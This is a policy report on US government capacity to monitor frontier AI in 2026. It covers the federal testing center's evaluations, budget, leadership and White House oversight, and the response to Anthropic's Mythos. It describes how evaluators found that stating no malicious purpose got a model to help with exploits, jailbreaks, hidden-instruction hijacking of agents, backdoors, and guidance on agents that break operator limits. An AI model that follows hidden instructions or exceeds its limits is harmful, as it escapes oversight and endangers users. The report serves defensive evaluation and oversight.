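# Government capacity to monitor frontier AI and dual-use biotechnology in the United States

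## What a government needs in order to monitor a technology

Frontier AI and modern biotechnology are both dual-use, meaning the same knowledge and tools serve beneficial and harmful ends. An AI model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them. The technique for building a virus from its genetic sequence is useful to vaccine researchers and would also be useful to someone planning an epidemic. To limit the harm, a government has to know what the technology can do. For AI, much of that knowledge is held by the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

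The gap between what a company knows about its product and what its overseer knows is called an information asymmetry. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wrote that competition keeps much of this knowledge secret, that what becomes public circulates mostly among specialists, and that briefings for policymakers in Washington are infrequent, general and sanitized.

### Six parts of capacity

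Capacity is a government body's practical ability to do its task. It has six parts: legal authority, access to the technology, staff who understand it, tools and computing power to test it, money, and independence. A body that lacks any one of these can fail even if it has the other five. Events in the United States in 2026 provide an example for each part.

A government needs the authority to obtain access to a technology, because even skilled testers cannot test what they do not receive. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks AI developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain new models before other trusted partners receive them, but developers may refuse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline.

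Authority is of limited use to an agency without access to the technology. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and can issue binding directives to the agencies that run them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed a marked jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. IFP reported that CISA still had no access to the model weeks after its release, so it could order agencies to prepare for such a model but could not test it.

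Besides access to a model, a government needs skilled staff who can interpret test results. An evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, may produce hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning. Staff read this reasoning to find out whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly written question.

A government needs tools partly because a rule may depend on a test that does not exist yet. Executive Order 14409 applies to "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold, but the order did not define the category. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, and until they had one, nobody could tell which models the order covered. Evaluators also need computing power, because they often have to run a model many times with different supporting software to see its best performance.

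The Commerce Department's AI testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. IFP, which was arguing for a larger budget, estimated that a minimal version of the center needs $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. Even with $26 million, IFP estimated, the center would have little ability to work with industry and foreign partners, so a small budget would also limit its access.

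Independence is the hardest part to measure. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (2026) on November 8, two former officials said the center, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. The story gives no example of this, and some people quoted in the debate think closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. But CAISSI had already stopped publishing its research, so outsiders cannot use it. They would also have little reason to trust any findings they suspected had been softened.

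### Finding out and imposing duties

Monitoring a technology means finding out what it does, while regulating it means imposing duties on the people who make or use it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does both for cars. It monitors them by running them into walls with crash test dummies inside and publishing the data, and it regulates them by prescribing safety standards.

Monitoring can change behavior even when no rule requires it to change. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. But monitoring itself sometimes requires a rule. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and for whistleblower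 protection. A duty to report is regulation, even if its only purpose is to inform the government. Monitoring and regulation are therefore distinct but overlap, and a government that rules out all new duties also limits what it can find out.

### The case for standing measurement

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments should build their own permanent infrastructure to track AI. They distinguished measurement, which gathers information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time to detect changes.

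They argue that officials use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they convene experts when a problem arises, which is slow. A better system could use the papers, test scores and figures on computing power that AI researchers constantly publish. Technologies also spend years in research before they reach the public, so a government that had tracked the research on synthetic images, for instance, could have thought about deepfakes well before they spread.

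Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test deployed systems for harm, follow research through publications and benchmarks, and assess how mature AI is in areas that matter for policy. One example they wanted to build on was a 2019 study in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. That study measured the systems at one point in time, and they wanted measurement to be continuous. They thought outside researchers could do some of the work, but that officials should choose the questions and keep the core data, partly to develop public employees who understand the technology.

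They also predicted that companies would otherwise deploy harmful systems that governments had no tools to address. Policymakers, surprised by deployments, would make hurried and ill-informed laws, and industry would fund its own measurement schemes, built around commercial interests.

Whittlestone and Clark's prediction about surprise has held up fairly well. According to IFP, after Anthropic released Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. These were executive actions rather than legislation, but they are close to what Whittlestone and Clark had in mind. This happened even though the United States already had a testing center. Whittlestone and Clark had foreseen that problem too, warning that a government might fund a "measurement body" that never quite connects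 to the officials who make decisions. They proposed starting with small projects that a specific policymaker had asked for.

Under the proposal, governments would study what any customer could buy. It explicitly did not advocate privileged access to companies' internal information, though it allowed for confidential sharing about security threats. By 2026 the government wanted pre-release access, the use of a model before its developer makes it available, which customer-level monitoring cannot provide.

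Cost is the easiest objection to answer. IFP's $84 million is roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. Matching what Britain spends on its AI testing institute as a share of the government budget would take about $850 million a year, but the United States doesn't need to start at that level. A federal store of sensitive details about AI models would also attract attackers, a less visible risk that the Congressional Research Service raises.

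Whittlestone and Clark cite the risk of capture, where an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees, as a reason for public measurement, since companies that write the standards can "mark their own work". But a public body that depends on those companies for models and expertise can also be captured. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which may reflect a sincere wish for competent oversight or a preference for an overseer it already knows. Measurement therefore needs public money and its own experts, and the risk of capture is not a reason for governments to leave it alone.

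The best-supported objection is that measurement lags behind the technology. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and within months AI models are often too capable for it to measure well. Slower methods give better results, but by the time those results arrive, the industry has already replaced the models tested.

### Does an AI model help a novice in the laboratory?

This trade-off is awkward in biology, for example. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a model helps an untrained person do laboratory work that could, if misused, lead to a weapon.

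The quick method is to test the model. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and a test-taker must pick every correct statement from a list. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, gives the model Beam a score of 52% on the text-only questions, compared with 21.1% for human experts. That score tied Beam for third place among 13 models. A test like this was reassuring when models did worse than experts, but now that they do better, it can no longer rule out a danger.

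A model's score also does not show what a person can do with the model. To measure this, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices written and computer-based problems. Some had AI models from mid-2025, and others had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high. On the virology test, novices with AI averaged 28%, while experts without it averaged 22%. An official who saw only these results might conclude that AI had largely removed the need for training.

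Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no technical instruction.

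The study had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants did them separately and never built a dangerous organism. The researchers registered their main outcome measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

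Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

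The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial does show that the large gains in written tests did not carry over to finished laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons: novices struggle to recognize a wrong answer, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, and some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

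The trial's results appeared on February 18, 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began. One of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that it cost $1.9 million and took four people's dedicated work for over a year. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. An official who reads the results in December 2026 learns about models from August 2025 or earlier.

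The main obstacle was a shortage of people who could run the operation, not money. The same author puts the cost of the virology test at $0.4 million and of LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. The author proposes holding such trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. This works only if a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it cannot do for a model that anyone can download.

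The two methods also need different institutions. A written benchmark needs biologists to write the questions, other experts to take the test for comparison, and engineers to run the models. It also needs computers and access to the models. The trial needed people to design and pilot laboratory tasks, an independent statistician, couriers to keep the judges from learning who was in which group, a biosafety committee, an ethics board's approval, and staff to recruit and pay participants. It also needed a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels of containment, with cell counters and a DNA-sequencing service. An office of software engineers has little of this, so IFP expects the federal testing center to develop its biological tests with other departments.

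The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provided part of the study's funding and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. Employees of several AI companies also helped with design and operations. These ties raise a question about the study's independence, but funders had no authority over the design, and advance registration left little room to distort the result. The third prediction from 2021 has partly come true because industry helped pay for the measurement, though it did not evidently do so in its own narrow interest.

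### Who does what in the federal government

No single federal agency regulates frontier AI. Executive Order 14409 does not require licensing and relies on agencies' existing powers and appropriations. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) lists research, testing, guidelines, standards and best practices, but no enforcement. The government has used "super intelligence" as its term for AI since an order of September 29, 2026. On that date the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Industry leaders also signed a voluntary safety agreement, which Trump called "self-policing and morally binding" (The American Bazaar, *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy*, 2026). By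 November 8 the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

The work falls to many bodies. Their main roles, as of November 2026 unless the table gives another date, are these:

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| CAISSI, within NIST | Evaluates AI models; has had no permanent director since its last one resigned in 2026 |
| NIST, in the Commerce Department | Develops measurements, guidelines and standards |
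| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department | Runs most export controls, including those on AI chips |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Leads the classified benchmark and the pre-release access framework under Executive Order 14409 (July 2026) |
| CISA | Defends civilian federal networks and helps protect critical infrastructure |
| Treasury Department | Leads a clearinghouse for information on AI-related cyber threats (July 2026) |
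| Energy and Homeland Security Departments | Hold expertise for testing models on chemical, biological and nuclear risks |
| Health and Agriculture Departments | Oversee laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens; the Health Department also funds much biomedical research |
| Office of Personnel Management | Recruits technical specialists through the US Tech Force |
| Super Intelligence Force | Has coordinated AI strategy since October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; reports to the president and the White House chief of staff |
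| Congress | Appropriates the money and could make testing compulsory |

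## The federal AI testing center, 2023 to 2026

CAISSI tests frontier models for the civilian side of the federal government. The Commerce Department created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), then renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its main work has changed little. It tests models that companies share with it or that anyone can download, and it writes voluntary guidance. During 2026, however, it lost two directors, was reportedly ordered to stop publishing test results, and came under informal White House management.

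### What each renaming changed

Under President Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new AISI and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing and transparency, the Associated Press reported. AISI drafted guidance, tested models with its British counterpart before their release, and set up a taskforce with other agencies in November 2024. Gina Raimondo, then secretary of commerce, called safe AI "a public safety and national security imperative".

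Raimondo's successor under President Trump, Howard Lutnick, turned AISI into CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But AISI had depended on voluntary cooperation, so there was little regulation to remove.

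Lutnick changed the center's focus to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign models, including any backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave), and to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The new mandate omits public safety, which Raimondo had included alongside national security. It also made CAISI the industry's primary point of contact in the government. The same small office now tests the companies' products and defends their interests abroad.

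A month later, the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI more tasks, including monitoring AI progress and bringing technical experts into government. IFP points out that the plan does not bind agencies, because it only sets out what they "should" do.

The center's second renaming changed almost nothing of substance. It followed the order of September 29, 2026, which changed the executive branch's term for AI, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the six tasks of 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". It no longer names NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner on standards and mentions only "NIST staff".

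### Testing by agreement

Under all three names, the center has had no power to make a company hand over a model, answer questions or delay a release. Under its mandate, it must "establish voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluators. It needs such an agreement to test a proprietary model in ways that an ordinary customer cannot, but not to test an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This probably helps explain why the standalone evaluations it has published since 2025 include several Chinese models. Their developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai, release their models' weights, while the leading American developers mostly do not.

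Developers that cooperate with the center can give it access that the public does not have. For a July 2026 report, CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, are separate from the model itself and are always on in the public versions. When they are on, a tester may mistake a refusal for an inability. Only the developer can supply a version without them, and it can stop doing so.

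The center also signs research agreements, which let a company and the government develop something together. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests. Scale announced the agreement in February 2025. It asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts put together 600 dual-use questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the resulting benchmark, DualChem. They averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. Models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway.

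DualChem appeared on October 28, 2026, 20 months after the agreement. It gave the government a test that it might have struggled to build alone, with questions that models have not seen in training, and gave Scale a way to showcase its work. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government must analyze the results and make the policy decisions, but that Scale could build such tests "over and over again" in other fields.

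The center also has a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Under the memorandum, the center supports the evaluation of AI when agencies buy it. This may give the center some indirect leverage, because a company that wants federal customers has a reason to accept testing.

The limits of a voluntary system are clearest when something goes wrong. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the center wrote with the two security agencies in October, covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. The agencies recommend ten practices, from building technical controls to sharing information publicly. All ten are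 voluntary, including the ninth, which is to notify the government.

### The TRAINS taskforce

The center's engineers do not know enough about nuclear material or nerve agents to test models in those areas without outside help. AISI therefore created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on November 20, 2024, and chaired it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Homeland Security Department, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health.

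Each TRAINS member lends specialists, technical infrastructure and other resources. Together, the members are meant to develop evaluations, assess national security risks, and carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Their work includes nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. TRAINS continued after the change of administration, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies.

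The taskforce addresses the center's shortage of expertise but not its lack of authority. A weapons laboratory can help write a better test, but the government still needs the developer's consent to run it on an unreleased model.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

Two evaluations from 2026 show what the center can do when it has access to a model. In the first, CAISI (2026) tested the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on May 1.

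CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check its setup, it first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them to suit a conclusion. Two were not public, so it was unlikely that any model had been trained on their questions. One of these was CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language.

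To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The method finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the scores, and it can compare models that did not take exactly the same tests. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

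On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched models that were only two months old.

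The gap varies widely between fields, which the single number does not show. DeepSeek scored 97% on one mathematics benchmark, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, but only 44% on PortBench, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. The blog Live in the Future argued that the gap might be weeks in mathematics and more than a year in cybersecurity. It also criticized CAISI for leaving out images, languages other than English, and finding information in very long texts, where DeepSeek might have done better.

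These are fair limits on what "eight months behind" means, but they do not show that the estimate is wrong for the fields CAISI tested. The cybersecurity result is also weakened because CAISI ran only some of the tasks in its main hacking benchmark on DeepSeek and used the statistical model to estimate the full score, 32%.

CAISI also reported a finding in DeepSeek's favor, which it could have left out if it wanted only to talk down Chinese models. It compared DeepSeek's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

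### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI completed its assessment on July 8, just over three weeks later, and published it on July 17. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's abilities as well as its resistance to misuse. These are some of the ability scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
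|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
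| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. This time CAISI also fitted a separate scale for cybersecurity, which partly addresses the complaint about combining fields. On that scale GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which put it only about four months behind. Yet Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable if the leading models have improved suddenly.

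The bottom rows of the table show that benchmarks become less useful as models improve. All five models scored above 97% in school mathematics, so the test barely separates them. Scores also depend on how the test is run. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics results were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and limits on how much text a model may process. The scores are therefore better for comparing models under the same conditions than for finding the most a model could do.

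In its misuse tests, CAISI first sent 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious purpose to GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attacks on software but state no malicious purpose, and the model refused none. A person could therefore get help with an attack by leaving out the motive. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested.

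The biology test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer could score as more dangerous than a brief correct one. Because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its tendency to refuse, CAISI treated the results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document that an AI agent reads. None of the 31 publicly known attacks worked on it. CAISI also built a system that kept devising new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models. That comparison used one task and one route of attack, so it is only weak evidence of general security.

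### Money and staff

News stories and budget documents contain several figures that readers can easily mistake for the center's budget. IFP gives the breakdown:

| Amount | What it is | Does it belong to the center? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | Yes |
| $10 million | Loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026 | Yes, but temporary |
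| About $15 million | The appropriation plus the 2026 share of the loan | Yes, for fiscal year 2026 |
| $173 million | NIST's fiscal year 2027 request for measurement and standards in critical and emerging technologies | Only $27 million of it |
| About $1.1 billion | The account that funds the core work of NIST's six laboratories | No |

The Technology Modernization Fund pays for technology projects across the federal government. Its loan to the center predates both the AI Action Plan and the name CAISI, and was for the narrower purpose of evaluating models and helping agencies adopt AI safely. The loan covers only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so the center cannot count on it for permanent salaries. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the center's allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

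The same story called the center "tiny", and its budget limits how many people it can employ. IFP puts the full annual cost of a technical employee at about $350,000. At that rate, the $10 million appropriation would pay for at most about 28 people, and $15 million for about 43, if the center spent nothing on computing power or contractors. These figures exclude staff lent by other agencies.

A staff of a few dozen can evaluate an open-weight model in three weeks, as the GLM-5.2 assessment shows. The same staff would have trouble doing this for every major American release while also writing standards, meeting companies and briefing officials.

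### Two directors in one spring

In April 2026 the administration hired the AI researcher Collin Burns to run the center and removed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, worked for three years at the research organization MITRE, and then advised the deputy secretary of commerce (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

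The Commerce Department confirmed on July 20 that Fall had resigned after about three months. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the resignation left the center without a permanent head while Washington was rethinking its approach to frontier models. A department official, however, told reporters that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim.

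Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its director only two weeks earlier, on July 6, and he had previously been dean of engineering at Purdue University. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director of the center within weeks, but on November 8, nearly 16 weeks later, Raman still held both jobs.

This turnover may matter more than it would at a regulator, which keeps its legal powers when its director leaves. The center has to persuade companies to share unreleased models voluntarily, and every new director has to earn their trust again.

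### What the center stopped publishing

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI because of national security concerns. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, sent a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He addressed it to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

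Some secrecy is arguably justified, because detailed results on a model's hacking ability could show attackers which model to use and for what. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA's expertise was vital and that foreign governments might try to steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

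The center's halt in publishing research, which the Associated Press reported in November, was not complete. NIST's list of the center's publications includes the GLM-5.2 assessment from July, joint work with the British institute, an item on Z.ai's next model (GLM-5.3), and the October guidance on control incidents. The GLM-5.2 assessment even gives scores for leading American models for comparison.

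On November 24, after the Associated Press story, the center also asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help that AI gives a person with a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. The subject is well chosen, since the center's own biology test of GLM-5.2 could not show whether the model's answers would help anyone.

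By early December 2026 the center was still publishing guidance, and it had published assessments of Chinese models after the reported order. The more serious gap concerns tests of American models before their release. The center most needs the companies' cooperation for these tests, and the public is least likely to get their results elsewhere.

### Reporting to the White House

The center formally belongs to NIST, but White House officials seem to have helped run it since spring. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by the news website The Information, said on October 12 that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier. That would be around April, when the center changed directors twice. Budd addressed his June letter to the same two men, which fits this account.

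According to the same report, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The plan fits the informal reporting line that two former officials described to the Associated Press in November. All these accounts rest on unnamed sources, but those sources include a White House official, a senior Commerce official and the two former officials, so the basic fact is probably right.

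Politics could shape the center's findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that the hope is for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in the public's interest. A White House that wanted to protect American AI companies could influence the findings without falsifying a score, by choosing which models the center tests, withholding an unfavorable result, or delaying it until after a model's release.

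The center never had strong protection against political interference. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who serves at the president's pleasure, rewrote its mandate by announcement in 2025. In practice, the center protected its findings by choosing benchmarks in advance, describing its settings, and publishing enough detail for others to check much of the work. The evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 show no obvious slant, and both include findings that favor the Chinese models, but outsiders can judge this only because the center published them.

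Supporters of the move argue that being close to the president could bring the center influence and money. The influence argument is stronger. Whittlestone and Clark had warned of a measurement body that never connects to decision-makers, and an office several levels down in the Commerce Department runs that risk. Officials who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross can explain a test result before the White House acts on it.

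There is less evidence so far for the argument about money. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, but it prepared that request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so White House co-management is unlikely to explain it. The Associated Press still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year in November, about seven months after Kratsios and Cairncross reportedly began to help run the center.

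## The government's response to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

While the White House was increasing its control over CAISI in the spring of 2026, the government twice had to respond to AI models that were unusually good at breaking into computer systems. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organizations, and federal agencies rushed to respond. In June, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic shut both off worldwide.

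### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the developers in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

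Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic has an interest in making its models sound powerful, but British government testers also found a large improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve puzzles at that level. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on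 average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test therefore shows that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network once inside, but it does not show that the model could defeat a well-defended one. CAISI was reportedly also testing the model in April, but it did not publish the scores in its GLM-5.2 assessment until July.

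### The federal reaction in April

The release did not completely surprise the administration. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that shortly before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned AI and technology chiefs about the security of their models.

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026) reported that most of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings, which helps explain how Bessent could gather them so quickly.

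The White House also set up the task force that IFP called hasty, but it was unclear who was leading the response. Congress had created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to coordinate such responses. The office had 85 full-time positions, and its director, Sean Cairncross, had told senators that he lacked a technical background in cybersecurity. Frazier (2026) argues in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that the office has few powers of its own and depends on the president's confidence in its director. Politico reported that Bessent pushed for executive action because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. In May, Trump called off the signing of a draft order on AI and cybersecurity hours before the ceremony, without warning Bessent or Cairncross. He signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2.

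### CISA's two-month wait

A separate dispute complicated agencies' access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred it from defense contracts. Anthropic was challenging the designation in court and could still do business with civilian agencies. But when agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos, the office said it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

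The NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, was using the model by April 21, while CISA, which helps protect power plants and banks, was not. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) could not establish whether turmoil at CISA had slowed its efforts to get access, but the agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director had just told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

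CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around the second week of June, two months after its release. According to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), Cairncross's office had still not set clear terms for how CISA should use the model. By then Anthropic had launched the model's successors.

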